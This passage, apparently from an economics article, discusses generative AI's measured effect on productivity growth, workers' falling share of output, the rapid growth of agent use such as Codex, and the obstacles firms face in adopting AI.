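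The measurements so far are more consistent with generative AI adding a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity growth than with it adding nothing or accounting for the whole pickup. Workers' estimates of the time they save imply about half a point, but may be too high. Surveys of executives imply a similar or smaller contribution. National statistics would take years to confirm an effect of this size.

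Most of the gain from faster productivity growth, whatever its cause, has not gone to employees. Hourly pay after inflation rose by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Workers received 52.7% of the value of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That fits the Danish finding that chatbot users were not paid more.

### Fast models and slower firms

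AI models have been improving much faster than companies have been changing. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms triple models' efficiency every year, and tests in which each new generation completes longer software tasks. Most of the measurements above therefore cover older tools. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the executives were surveyed before most of the growth in agent use.

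*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest among people who were not software developers. Nearly everyone at OpenAI, where several members of the research team work, used it, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. In June the typical researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much text and code with the company's tools as in the previous November, and the typical legal employee 13 times as much. These figures measure how much the models wrote, so they don't show how much more useful work the staff got done.

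Companies that do not make AI face many of the obstacles that factory owners did. At a dinner Peck attended, one executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the spending had achieved. Brian Elliott, of the consulting firm Charter, said AI had made it faster to write code but not to decide what to do with it. Some banks have held back because they might be liable if an AI agent bought something a customer did not want. Anthropic, which sells AI to such companies, listed their resistance to change as an obstacle to its growth when it filed to go public.

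Baslandze and colleagues found that most of the money surveyed firms spent on AI went on subscriptions, services and training. Few firms bought equipment or built their own systems, as many had during the computer boom of the 1990s. A subscription is quick to start, so companies can try AI without waiting for old equipment to wear out. It also lets them add AI to jobs they have not redesigned.

The share of working hours that Americans say in a survey AI saves them hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 2.16% to 2.17%, although the use of agents rose sharply. Many new agent users may have switched from chatbots. The survey may also miss some of the gain because its highest answer is "more than four hours a week", so someone whose agents save them 20 hours gives the same answer as someone who saves five.
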